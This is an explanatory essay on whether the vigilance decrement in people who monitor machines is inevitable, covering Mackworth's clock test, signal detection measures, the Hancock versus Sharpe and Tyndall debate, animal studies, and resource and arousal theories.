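# Is the Vigilance Decrement Inevitable When People Monitor Machines?

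## What the vigilance decrement is and what would make it inevitable

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to notice rare events the longer they watch for them. They miss more events, respond more slowly to the ones they catch, or both. Psychologists have studied the decline since the Second World War, when it affected airborne radar operators. It now matters wherever a person watches a machine do a job, as in aircraft cockpits, power station control rooms and offices where people check an AI system's output. This shared labour, or hybrid work, usually depends on the person noticing when the machine goes wrong. That safeguard weakens in every job that involves long watching if the decrement is unavoidable, but if particular features of a job cause it, the job's designers may be able to remove them.

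### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that indicated German submarines. The longer the observers watched, the more blips they missed. They had extensive training and an obvious reason to try hard, as the National Research Council chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* points out, so laziness was an unlikely explanation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the practical question was how long a radar operator's shift should be.

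Mackworth's answer, published in 1948, came from an experiment with a blank white clock face and a 6-inch pointer that moved once a second. According to *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review written for Sandia National Laboratories, the pointer ordinarily moved 0.3 inch along the circumference but occasionally jumped 0.6 inch. Participants had to press a key whenever they saw one of these double jumps, in sessions of up to two hours. Shalev puts the number of double jumps at 12 in 20 minutes, or one in every hundred movements.

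Detections fell sharply between the first half-hour and the second, and more slowly after that. Shalev calls the fall drastic, while the National Research Council chapter puts it at about 10 percent after 30 minutes. A loss of that size is serious when the missed signal is a submarine, but it is far from a collapse. Other laboratories found similar curves, and *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, reproduces three of them. In one, detections fell from nearly 85% to about 75%. In the other two, they fell from roughly 67% and 72% to slightly above 50%.

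The usual figures for the timing of the decline come from the psychologist Warren Teichner, who pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals in *Predicting Human Performance III* (1972). On average, detection fell by about 10 percentage points, with half of the loss in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it by 35 minutes. The size of the loss varied widely, with about as many experiments below 10 points as above. The largest losses came from tasks that kept the eyes constantly moving or adjusting, such as following a sweeping clock hand.

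The starting point of these curves is also unreliable. Few of the studies had properly measured how well people detected the signals before the watch began, so Teichner used the best score from the first 30 minutes. A best score is partly luck, which makes later scores look worse by comparison. But many studies averaged their results over blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which would have hidden the earliest and steepest part of any fall. Teichner described the decline curve as "more presumed than established". Many later experiments have reproduced the decline, but the 10-point figure is best read as a rough average for simple laboratory tasks.

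### The features of a vigilance task

According to See, later laboratory studies copied four features of the clock test. The watch is long and unbroken, lasting at least 30 minutes. The signals are weak but clearly visible to an observer who is alert to them. They are rare and come without warning. The machine determines when they appear, regardless of what the observer does. The basic form of the test also gave no feedback, so observers did not find out when they had missed a double jump.

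The second feature is that an alert person can see the signal, so a miss late in the session suggests a problem with the watching rather than bad eyesight or an impossible task.

Supervising automation often has the same features because of how engineers divide the work. Bainbridge (1983) explains in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever they don't know how to automate. The operator must still watch that the automatic system is working, and either take over or call someone more experienced when it is not. A good automatic system seldom fails, so the signals are rare, and it runs for hours at its own pace. It can also make the signals weaker, because a controller that keeps correcting for a developing fault hides the trend until the fault is beyond control.

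AI tools can change a job in the same direction. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) cite AI-assisted radiology and software that flags anomalies in intensive care. In their account, a person who used to look for problems now oversees an algorithm's output and handles the exceptions.

Traditional experiments, however, used a plain display, a single type of signal and a single key to press. See points out that a baggage screener looks at cluttered images that may contain many kinds of threat, and has to do more than acknowledge a threat when it appears. Some supervisors also have other duties that interrupt the watch. A result from the clock test therefore applies to a job only to the extent that the job shares the test's features.

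### Measuring the decline

Counting missed signals does not explain why people missed them. An observer may have become worse at telling a double jump from a single one, or may see as well as ever but want to be surer before pressing the key. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up in the early 1960s, separates these possibilities by looking at both misses and false alarms. The hit rate, H, is the share of signals that the observer reports, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of non-signals that the observer reports as signals.

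The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some evidence that a signal is present. Perception is noisy, so the amount of evidence varies from one event to the next, following a bell curve. Signals give more evidence on average, so their curve sits to the right of the curve for non-signals, but the two overlap. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A criterion of zero is neutral, a positive one is cautious and a negative one is lenient. The formulas are:

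d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Both formulas follow from the two curves. Suppose the non-signal curve peaks at 0, the signal curve peaks at d′ and the threshold is at k. The false alarm rate is the area under the non-signal curve beyond k, so z(F) = −k. The hit rate is the area under the signal curve beyond k, so z(H) = d′ − k. Therefore z(H) − z(F) = d′. The distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the threshold is k − d′/2, which equals −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, the formula for c.

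Suppose an observer starts a watch with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and the hit rate later falls to 69%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Later, if false alarms fall too | 69% | 7% | 1.97 | 0.49 |
| Later, if false alarms stay the same | 69% | 16% | 1.49 | 0.25 |

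Either way, the observer now misses 31 signals in every 100 instead of 16. In the first case sensitivity has hardly moved. The observer has become more cautious and reports less of everything, real signals included. In the second case sensitivity has dropped by a quarter. (The criterion rises here as well, although the threshold has stayed where it was. The signal curve has moved closer to the non-signal curve and taken the midpoint with it.)

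The difference matters for fixing the problem. The cautious observer can return to 84% hits and 16% false alarms by going back to the old threshold. The less sensitive observer can also get back to 84% hits by reporting more doubtful cases, but false alarms would rise to about 31%. Researchers disagree about which of these changes happens during a watch. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* reports evidence of both, along with lapses of attention, in a single experiment.

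### Other reasons why people miss signals

A decrement is a decline over time, so missing many signals does not show that one has occurred. Someone who catches half the signals in the first ten minutes and half in the last ten has no decrement but is still a poor monitor. The National Research Council chapter describes experiments with roughly this pattern. Observers watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and showed little or no decrement, but they fell far short of catching every signal.

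The same confusion arose over the RAF's Coastal Command. Lancaster University's *Improving Sighting Efficiency* recounts that crews' sighting performance held steady throughout ten-hour flights, and that some officials took this as a good sign. But steady performance can still be too low, and the same studies found that the crews were not looking far enough to either side and that correcting this would improve the chances of a sighting by 20%.

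Fatigue over a whole shift is also a separate problem. It builds up over hours or days and depends on sleep and the time of day. Sharpe and colleagues note that radiologists take longer and make less accurate diagnoses after an overnight shift. The decrement sets in within minutes, and in Mackworth's experiment a half-hour break was enough to undo it, though a break that short will not make up for a lost night's sleep.

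Studies do not always separate the vigilance decrement from fatigue. In one that See describes, thirty ships' officers stood four-hour watches in a bridge simulator for eight days and took a separate vigilance test at the beginning and end of each watch. They reacted more slowly and had more lapses at the end. Although See counts this as a vigilance decrement, it is at least as good a measure of how tired four hours of duty had made them. The test did not measure how well they noticed events at sea as the watch went on.

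Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Complacency depends on the machine's track record rather than the time since the last break, so it can be present from the first minute of a shift. Forcing people to look is not a reliable cure. Traditionally, operators had to keep a written log of the readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It may be sensible to look only occasionally at a machine that almost never fails, so to show complacency, a researcher has to say how much checking would have been appropriate.

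### The universal claim and the conditional claim

People who call the decrement inevitable may be making a universal claim, that sustained monitoring produces a decrement however the work is designed. They may instead be making a conditional claim, that a decrement follows from certain task conditions that only some designs impose.

Shalev comes close to the universal claim, concluding from Mackworth's study that people cannot maintain performance over long periods. Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source of information "on which very little happens", and concluded that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is humanly impossible and has to be done by automatic alarms. This argument applies only to sources on which little happens, so a job that gave the operator more to do might not produce the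 same decline. Sharpe and colleagues argue more cautiously that biology may limit attention, but they call this an open empirical question and accept that the structure of the task affects how large the decline is.

One sound case of stable performance would refute the claim that the decrement is inevitable, but further examples of decline cannot prove it, because the next design might be different. In a sound case, the person must still be watching for rare signals over a long, unbroken period. There must also be enough signals to reveal a decline. With 12 signals in a half-hour, a drop of 10 percentage points is about one extra miss per person, which a small study could easily fail to detect. Researchers also need to record false alarms, since an observer who starts reporting almost everything can keep the hit rate up while becoming less able to tell signals from non-signals.

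One famous case fails on the first of these points. In 1952 the psychologist Brian Shackel took the clock test on several nights in a row without sleep, and his scores did not get worse. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, it emerged years later that Shackel had been pacing the room, counting the clicks and checking whether the pointer had gone further than the count allowed. Participants had 15 seconds to respond, so a late check usually still scored a hit. His result shows that a person can find double jumps for hours by counting, but it is little evidence about whether a person can keep watching for them. However, if defenders of the universal claim dismiss every stable result on the grounds that the person was not really monitoring, their claim becomes true by definition and useless to designers.

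A study at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, is harder to dismiss. According to See, Pigeau and colleagues inserted simulated aircraft tracks, indistinguishable from real ones, into the live air picture and recorded whether operators detected them. Time on task had no overall effect, but operators on the midnight shift did show a decrement. See considers this entirely consistent with earlier laboratory work, but that conclusion seems hasty. A decline at night but not across the shifts as a whole is what we would expect if the conditional claim were true, although the lack of an overall effect does not prove that performance was perfectly stable.

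To test the conditional claim, researchers need to change the conditions supposed to cause the decrement, such as the pace of events or the lack of feedback. If the decline stays about the same size, that counts against the claim. Finding a decrement in one more job does not, because that job may have the conditions that cause one. The test is meaningful only if the claim's supporters name those conditions in advance.

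Refuting the universal claim would show that some monitoring job can avoid the decrement, but it would leave open whether a given employer can redesign a given job to do so. Sometimes the troublesome condition is outside the designer's control. Submarines were rare in the Bay of Biscay, and no change to the radar set would have made them common. Designers can sometimes add artificial signals, but Bainbridge warned against doing this by making a computer fail more often, because the operator would then stop trusting it.

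## The case that designers create the decline and the case that biology does

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued since 2013 that the people who design monitoring jobs create the decrement. Benjamin Sharpe and Ian Tyndall, psychologists at the University of Chichester, argue that it reflects limits in the human brain that no design can fully remove. Hancock's position resembles the conditional claim and theirs resembles the universal claim, although concessions in Sharpe's later work bring the two positions closer together.

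### Hancock's argument

Hancock's *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) uses vigilance as a test case for how far laboratories create the mental processes that psychologists discover in them. People in a vigilance task are watching something they would not choose to watch. Someone else, whom Hancock calls the external arbiter, requires them to watch and decides what counts as a signal. A double jump of Mackworth's pointer, for example, mattered only because Mackworth said it did. Hancock thinks researchers often overlook the arbiter's role.

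Hancock sees a decline in detected signals as a reasonable adjustment to poor conditions rather than a loss of capacity, although it counts as worse performance by the arbiter's standard. He suggests calling it an "invigilant" increment instead of a vigilance decrement, meaning that people increasingly stop watching. He also thinks outside pressure to keep attending helps explain why long watches are stressful.

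Hancock therefore calls the decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for an illness caused by treatment. An employer assigns someone to watch a machine as a safeguard, and the assignment itself causes the inattention. If so, designers are responsible, not operators, and the remedy is to design work that does not need enforced monitoring. *On The Nature Of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2017) adds that the subject will matter more as automation spreads, since almost any automated system may need someone to watch it.

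This argument combines two possible causes, the compulsion to watch and the design of the display. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, read Hancock as blaming the display. But the two causes can occur separately, since someone can be ordered to watch a good display or volunteer to watch a bad one. To separate their effects, researchers would have to compare people who chose to watch a display with people who had no choice. Real jobs may also involve less compulsion than experiments do. Wohleber et al. point out that people who monitor for a living often get breaks from the task, which is one reason researchers doubt that laboratory results carry over to work.

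Radar crews were missing submarines before Mackworth built his clock, so the decrement is not purely a product of the laboratory. This barely weakens Hancock's wider argument, since the crews were also under orders. Sentries are harder for the argument to explain, because they also have to watch for long periods when little happens, but no designer created the need to look out for an enemy at night.

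### Whether design can remove the decrement

Hancock, Volante and Szalma (2016), in *Defeating the Vigilance Decrement*, looked for ways to defeat the decrement "predominantly by design". They started from the psychologist Raja Parasuraman's classification of vigilance tasks by event rate and by the kind of comparison the observer makes. In some tasks the observer compares each event with a standard held in memory, while in others everything needed for the comparison is on the display. The classification was meant to identify the tasks that consistently produce a decline. It also supported resource theory, because the decline seemed to result from the demands on memory.

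After reviewing the research published since then, Hancock and colleagues concluded that the boundaries between these types of task are easily broken. They see this as good news for designers, who may be able to move a task out of the group that produces a decline. But if the boundaries are unreliable, a task that looks safe may also produce a decline. The paper's abstract describes its synthesis of earlier work as a precursor to finding remedies, and the paper does not report a redesigned job in which people watched for hours without getting worse.

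Mackworth's own experiments offer more direct support. According to *The vigilance decrement*, he found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, whereas urging people to pay attention had no effect. The observers were similar in each case, so the arrangement of the task clearly mattered. But we would also expect people to recover after a break if watching used up some capacity that rest restores.

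### The argument from biology

Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that "perfect vigilance", meaning absolute and uninterrupted awareness of one's surroundings, is impossible. They say that attention rises and falls several times a second. Focused attention also depends on a pattern of activity in the brain's noradrenaline system that cannot continue indefinitely, and some nerve cells adapt to continued use and need time to recover. The brain network involved in rest and mind-wandering serves useful functions, such as consolidating memories, so they regard some drifting of attention as necessary.

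They then consider people who seem to escape the limit, including elite soldiers, experienced meditators, people in a "flow" state and people who take the stimulant modafinil. In their view, these people manage their attention unusually well but still have the same limit.

Perfect vigilance is impossible, but that does not imply a decrement, because dips this brief could cause misses at the same rate throughout a watch. Many signals also outlast the dips, as when a suspicious bag stays on an X-ray screen for seconds. Sharpe and Tyndall have less evidence of change with time on task, but they do report that brief episodes of sleep and lapses of attention become more common the longer people work, even when they are not short of sleep.

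Sharpe and colleagues (2026) cite a review, also led by Sharpe, that found performance falling within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding tasks. They accept that experience and feedback affect the size of the decline, but argue that motivation and training cannot reliably overcome it. Sharpe and Tyndall go further in *Designing for human attention*, saying that the decline appears in all populations, settings and levels of training, and that this universality reflects biological limits.

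### How well the cited studies support it

Sharpe and colleagues say that effect sizes in the occupational studies often exceed 0.70, and take this to mean that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance. The statistic is partial eta squared:

η²p = variation due to time / (variation due to time + unexplained variation)

When a study tests the same people repeatedly, this formula leaves out the differences between them, which can be much larger than the effect of time. Suppose ten observers start with scores spaced evenly from 50% to 86%, and during the watch five lose 4 points and the other five lose 6. Partial eta squared is 0.96, but time on task accounts for less than 5% of the total variation in scores. A high value does help Sharpe's case, because it shows that people declined consistently, but it doesn't show that the decline was large.

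The evidence that expertise cannot prevent a decline is weaker than it looks. Sharpe and Tyndall's 2025 paper cites a study by Matthews and colleagues as showing that elite soldiers can stay vigilant for longer than usual. Their later essay cites the same study to show that training cannot keep vigilance high indefinitely. Both statements may be true, but shifts end, and an employer needs to know whether training can keep performance steady until the next break. The 2025 paper also claims that close examination shows a decline in elite performers, and it cites a book on team training and a study of mindfulness training as support. According to its title, the mindfulness study found that training *reduced* mind-wandering.

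Sharpe and colleagues describe the effect of motivation as real but modest, citing a study of students who took part in experiments early or late in the semester. That comparison is weak evidence of how much a strong incentive could achieve. *Designing for human attention* describes a better test, by Hopstaken and colleagues. When participants learned that the remaining length of the task depended on how well they did, their accuracy returned to the level of the first few blocks. This recovery is hard to explain if the earlier decline was a loss of capacity. It fits Hancock's view that observers adjust their effort to the circumstances, although a recovery near the end of a session doesn't show that people could have kept up the effort throughout.

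Some of the other evidence is not about the decrement at all:

- **Brain imaging.** Sharpe and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Langner and Eickhoff as evidence that performance consistently falls with time on task. Its main result was a map of the brain regions involved in sustained attention.
- **Nuclear operators.** They support a claim that operators disengage over time with a paper by Sarter and Woods on mode errors, in which people lose track of what an automated system is set to do. Someone can make that mistake in the first minute.
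- **Aviation incidents.** Sharpe and Tyndall say that failures of vigilance contribute to about 20% of aviation incidents. This figure would include people who were inattentive from the start, so it does not measure a decline.
- **A train crash.** *Designing for human attention* opens with a fatal derailment in New York in 2013, and calls the driver's lapse inevitable given enough time on task. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had fallen asleep because of undiagnosed sleep apnoea.

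The lifeguard studies are more relevant because they measured detection as the watch went on. Sharpe and colleagues report declines after as little as five minutes. Experience, working memory and the number of bathers affected the decline but never eliminated it. By contrast, Sharpe and Tyndall cite research on industrial process control in which operators could keep direct control for up to 45 minutes before the decrement became a serious concern. If both figures are right, the time people can watch effectively varies ninefold between jobs. That is compatible with a biological limit, but the design of the job may explain much of the difference.

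### Spiders, rats and dolphins

If other species also show a decrement, it can't depend on anything specific to human jobs. Melrose and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance all the way down*, looked for one in jumping spiders. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces their comparison of spiders and people over three periods of about four minutes each. Human detections fell from around 80% to 70%, and the spiders' fell from 57% to 40%.

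The spiders' senses might simply have stopped responding to a repeated stimulus. The researchers tried two ways of reversing such habituation, and neither appeared to have any effect. They concluded that more than habituation caused the decrement, though this assumes that their methods would have worked on a habituated spider. In a follow-up study by Humphrey and colleagues, caffeine reduced the spiders' decrement.

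Rats show a similar pattern. *The vigilance decrement* describes a study by Grottick and Higgins in which two-year-old rats, which are old for the species, detected fewer signals as time went on. Nicotine, amphetamine and caffeine each reversed the decline. The drugs changed the animal, not the task, so the state of the nervous system must affect the size of the decrement. The results don't show whether the undrugged rats were unable to keep watching or just less inclined to. Hancock could also reply that the spiders and rats had an external arbiter too, because an experimenter chose their task and signals.

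Dolphins are the apparent exception. Ridgway, Carder, Finneran et al. (2006), in *Dolphin continuous auditory vigilance for five days*, tested two bottlenose dolphins in five sessions of 120 hours each, with no scheduled breaks. A half-second tone sounded every 30 seconds. At random intervals of 4 to 24 minutes, a 1.5-second tone replaced it, and the dolphin had about 20 seconds to press a paddle. The dolphins detected 87% to 99% of the longer tones, depending on the session.

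The paper reports that the dolphins showed no sign of a vigilance decrement, but misses rose in two of the five sessions. In one, they rose from 0 on the first day to 10 on the last, out of roughly 90 targets a day. In the other, they rose from 7 to 22, out of about 100. All 22 came at night, when the dolphin ignored every target for four hours and appeared to be asleep. In the remaining three sessions, the dolphins missed no more targets on the fifth day than on the first.

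These results also can't show a decline within the first hour like the one Mackworth found, because the dolphins heard only about four targets an hour and the researchers compared whole days. But a lasting decrement of the usual human size seems unlikely, at least in the best sessions. If detections had fallen by 10 points in the first half-hour and stayed down, the dolphins could hardly have averaged 97% or 99% over five days.

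Ridgway and colleagues suspect that the dolphins coped by sleeping with one half of the brain at a time. Earlier recordings had shown that dolphins can sleep this way, but this study tracked behaviour, breathing and blood chemistry rather than brain activity, so this is a conjecture. If it is correct, the dolphins' success depended on biology that people lack. Their task was also unusually favourable. They heard two tones a minute, whereas Mackworth's observers saw sixty pointer movements. Every correct response brought a buzzer and a fish, which gave the dolphins the feedback that helped Mackworth's observers and a reason to keep listening. The experiment doesn't show how much of the result came from the dolphins and how much from the task.

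### What universality can and cannot show

A decline across many laboratory tasks is weaker evidence if the tasks are alike. Researchers who want to study the decrement have good reason to use a task that produces one, and many copied the main features of the clock test. Cabrall et al. (2016) checked published tasks for 18 classic features. On average, vigilance tasks outside driving had 64% of the features, while driving tasks had 36%. The true gap may be smaller, since the driving studies left another 46% of the features unspecified, compared with 13% for the others. Even so, the word "vigilance" covers quite different activities, and the classic experiments are not a representative sample of monitoring jobs.

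Averages can also make a decline look more common than it is. If half of a group lose 20 percentage points and the other half lose nothing, the group's average falls by 10. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that a decline does not always occur and may be easier to see in a group than in an individual. To show that everyone declines, researchers need enough signals per person to measure each person's decline.

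None of this rules out a biological limit, because a limit that everyone has can still matter only in some jobs. Everyone may eventually fail at unbroken watching, yet never reach that point in a job with regular interruptions or useful feedback. Sharpe and colleagues come close to accepting this when they write that the distinction between hard and soft limits may be too blunt for what is probably a matter of degree and context, and that the evidence for a fixed limit is not decisive.

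Hancock's argument has a similar gap. A design can trigger the decline without being its only cause. If changing the display prevents a decline, the old display was necessary to produce it, but the observer's nervous system may have been necessary too. Calling the decline an "appropriate" adjustment also doesn't show that observers could choose otherwise. Mackworth's observers did not improve when he urged them to attend, and the wartime radar crews kept missing submarines even though they had strong reasons to find them.

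### Agreement on redesign and disagreement about its limits

The two sides have hardly answered each other. *American Psychologist*, which published Hancock's 2013 article, printed a three-page follow-up called *Finding Vigilance Through Complex Explanations for Complex Phenomena* (2014). But Sharpe and colleagues cite nothing by Hancock in their 2026 paper, and Sharpe and Tyndall cite only his work from 1989 in theirs. This is a pity, because their practical advice overlaps. Both think it is wrong to blame operators for the decline and want employers to change the work. Sharpe and Tyndall would give continuous watching to machines and keep people for tasks that need judgement or an understanding of context. Hancock also wants to end enforced monitoring.

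The two groups disagree about what redesign can achieve when someone still has to watch. Hancock and colleagues hope to eliminate the decrement, and if they are right, people could safely monitor a well-designed system for much longer than today's laboratory results suggest. Sharpe and colleagues expect some decline to remain, so they want standards limiting how long anyone may monitor without a break. They also propose experiments that vary the event rate, feedback and team arrangements to find out how firm the limits are.

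They might also disagree about monitoring the operator. Sharpe and colleagues favour systems that use brain activity or pupil size to detect when attention is failing, and then change the task or call for help. Hancock's argument is a reason for caution, because a device that checks whether people are watching could make the monitoring feel even more enforced. Employers currently have little basis for relying on such devices. Sharpe and colleagues know of no safety-critical industry that has set standards the devices must meet before they are trusted with operational decisions.

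## Resource, arousal and effort-allocation theories of the decline

Hancock disagrees with Sharpe's group about whether observers become unable to keep watching or stop because the watch no longer seems worth the effort. Theories of the decrement divide in a similar way. Resource theory holds that watching uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the observer can restore it. Arousal theory holds that monotony causes the decline by lowering alertness. On effort-allocation accounts, observers still have the capacity to watch but increasingly spend it on something else. The difference matters to employers because observers need rest or easier work if resource theory is right, but easier work could worsen their performance if they are drowsy or unmotivated.

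### Resource theory

Suppose an inspector sees a new part every three seconds and has to decide whether it is faulty. Each decision takes some mental capacity, and because a faulty part could appear at any moment, the inspector can never stop deciding. The inspector uses up capacity faster than it recovers, so less is left for later parts and the inspector misses more of the faulty ones.

In resource theory, vigilance declines because people use resources faster than they can replenish them (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009, *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance*; Fraulini et al., 2017, *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*). Helton and Russell (2015) add that these are the executive resources that control and direct thinking, not a general supply of willpower.

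Observers report that vigilance tasks are demanding, although psychologists once regarded them as tedious but undemanding. *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) cites several studies in which observers gave high scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that combines ratings of mental demand, effort, frustration and other burdens into a workload score from 0 to 100. In other studies, observers became more restless and tired during the watch and reported more headaches. Resource theory predicts this kind of strain, but observers also reported getting sleepier, which fits arousal theory at least as well.

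The physical evidence comes from measurements of blood flow in the brain. When part of the brain works harder, it produces more carbon dioxide, which widens the blood vessels and increases blood flow. Warm and colleagues measured the speed of the flow with a small ultrasound probe in a headband. The probe is aimed through the temple at the middle cerebral artery, which carries about 80% of the blood in each half of the brain. It can track changes from moment to moment while a person works, but it cannot show which region within that half is active.

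In the first of these experiments, Mayleben and colleagues had observers watch pairs of lines for small differences in length for 30 minutes. Detections and blood flow both fell over that time. Blood flow stayed level in a control group that looked at the same lines for 30 minutes without having to respond, so the fall seems to come from doing the task rather than from looking at a dull display. Flow was also faster in observers who had to compare the lines with a remembered length than in those who only had to compare the two lines with each other. Shaw and colleagues later found that detections and blood flow also fell together in a 40-minute task, whether people were watching for short flashes or listening for short bursts of noise.

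Hitchcock and colleagues then tried to spare observers the need to watch constantly. The observers monitored a simulated air traffic display for 40 minutes, looking for aircraft on a collision course. Some heard a recorded voice say "look" up to ten seconds before a collision course appeared. Performance did not decline in the group whose warnings were perfectly reliable. It declined in the groups whose warnings were 80% or 40% reliable, and it declined most in the group with no warnings. When the aircraft were faint, blood flow in the right half of the brain followed the same order by the end, from highest with perfect warnings to lowest with none. When the aircraft were easy to see, the warnings did not affect blood flow.

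These experiments link blood flow to the work of watching, but they don't show that watching depletes a resource. Warm and colleagues themselves say that active brain tissue draws more blood. Flow would therefore also fall if observers tried less hard, and it would stay level in a control group that had no effort to withdraw.

Resource theorists also interpret high flow in two ways. They took it as a sign that the harder task was using more resources in the line experiment, but that the warned observers had more resources left in the air traffic experiment. Both interpretations may be correct, but if high flow can mean either greater use of resources or a larger remaining supply, flow is poor evidence that resources are running low.

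The timing of the decline is also awkward to explain. In *The abbreviated vigilance task and cerebral hemodynamics*, Helton, Hollander and colleagues (2007) used a 12-minute task in which letters flashed about once a second and students pressed a key whenever they saw an O. Detections fell from 96% to 88% in the first experiment and from almost 100% to 92% in the second. Neither blood flow, measured in the first experiment, nor blood oxygen, measured in the second, changed significantly over time.

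Only 12 students did the task in the blood-flow experiment, so Helton and colleagues could have missed a modest fall. Warm and colleagues suggest that blood flow may take longer than 12 minutes to decline. That is possible, but the students were already missing more letters by then. A later fall in blood flow can't have caused those misses, though it could be a delayed sign of whatever did.

### Measuring resources separately from performance

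The main problem with resource theory is that researchers seldom measure resources independently of performance. If the only sign of depletion is that an observer misses more signals, "depletion" is just another name for the misses, not an explanation of them. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls the theory "at best a qualitative and vague model".

Some researchers have tried to identify a physical resource. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, propose glycogen, a stored form of glucose. Astrocytes, a type of brain cell, hold a reserve of it that neurons can draw on when they need more energy than the blood supplies. If researchers could show that glycogen runs down before detections fall, resource theory would have the independent measure it needs.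 So far the evidence is thin. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites research in which low blood sugar had no effect on sustained attention. Glycogen might have made up the shortfall, but the review concludes that more work is needed to show whether glucose or glycogen plays a causal role.

Researchers can also test the theory by varying a task's demands. Having to remember what a signal looks like should use extra capacity and so produce a steeper decline. The results are mixed. Guidetti and colleagues describe an experiment by Desmond and colleagues in which the decline was steeper in the version that did not rely on memory. Curley, Rhodes and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, gave 30 adults tasks with and without a memory load. Accuracy fell from 91% in the first quarter to 89% afterwards, with no significant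 difference between the tasks. False alarms were more common without the memory load, the opposite of what Curley and colleagues had predicted.

A later version of the theory, by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, replaces the single supply with several, such as separate ones for sight and hearing. Performance then depends on whether a task keeps drawing on the same supply. This may be more realistic, but every extra supply makes the theory easier to fit to results that are already known.

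Another problem is that observers may not lose the ability to tell signals from non-signals, which resource theorists expect them to lose. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, observers judged 40 events a minute, a pace chosen to put them under pressure. They became more cautious and had more lapses, but this ability did not decline.

### When resource theory implies a decline

Even if resource theory is correct, it doesn't follow that every long watch produces a decrement. The theory is about the balance between two rates:

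change in supply per minute = recovery − demand

Suppose an observer starts with 100 units of capacity, recovers 2 units a minute and needs at least 70 to perform well. A task that uses 4 units a minute reduces the supply by 2 each minute. Performance starts to suffer after 15 minutes, and after half an hour the observer has 40 units left. A half-hour break would bring the supply back to 100, much as a break of that length restored Mackworth's observers. But a task that uses only 2 units a minute never reduces the supply, and the observer could keep watching indefinitely.

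Recovery might instead speed up as the supply runs down. Suppose the observer regains 5% of the missing capacity each minute. The supply would then fall during any task until recovery matched demand. If the task used 4 units a minute, the supply would level off at 20 of its 100 units, far too few to perform well, but at 1 unit a minute it would level off at 80 and performance would never suffer. This version also produces a steep early fall followed by a gentler one, which is roughly what Mackworth found.

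Resource theory therefore supports the claim that the decrement is inevitable only if all monitoring uses up resources faster than people can restore them while monitoring. The theory does not require this. The observers with perfect warnings kept up their performance for 40 minutes, but they could rest between warnings, so they were hardly watching continuously.

### Arousal theory

According to arousal theory, performance declines because observers have too little to do. Someone who sees the same display hundreds of times habituates to it. Activity also declines in the brainstem and thalamus, which help keep the rest of the brain alert. The observer then responds weakly to everything, including signals, and misses some of them.

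Stimulants provide the best evidence that low arousal causes the decrement. Mackworth found in 1950 that amphetamine reduced it, and caffeine improved performance on the 12-minute letter task that Helton and colleagues later used. The caffeinated spiders and the rats on nicotine fit the same pattern. Lack of sleep, which lowers arousal, makes the decrement worse. But a stimulant might also increase a person's capacity or make a dull task more appealing, so these drug effects don't establish that low arousal caused the decline. A drug can also raise performance throughout a watch without reducing the decline.

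Low arousal may explain slow reactions better than missed signals. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (Luna, Tortajada and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes deciding whether an event is a signal from reacting quickly to an event that always needs a response. In a typical test of quick reactions, people stop a counter as soon as it appears. Performance on such tests is particularly sensitive to sleep loss and caffeine.

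The usual objection to arousal theory is that observers find vigilance tasks tiring and stressful, which Guidetti and colleagues write that the early arousal theories could not explain. If monotony merely made people drowsy, we might expect them to describe the task as restful. But reports of strain are compatible with a loss of alertness that observers are struggling to resist, because staying alert in dull conditions can itself be hard work, as it is on a long drive at night. Warm and colleagues note that observers fidget more as the watch goes on, which could be an attempt to keep themselves awake.

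Direct measurements are a bigger problem for arousal theory. Davies and Parasuraman concluded in 1982 that two classic measures of arousal, heart rate and skin conductance, do not reliably track vigilance. When Becker and colleagues played the sound of a passing jet, observers became worse at telling signals from non-signals and reported a higher workload, although the theory predicts that noise should help a drowsy observer.

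An arousal theorist could answer that the jet was too stimulating. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* explains that people do best when the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem area that releases noradrenaline, is moderately active. With too little activity they disengage, and with too much they respond to everything. This is a reasonable account of the biology, but it makes the theory hard to test. Unless researchers specify the best level of arousal in advance, they can attribute any poor performance to too little or too much arousal.

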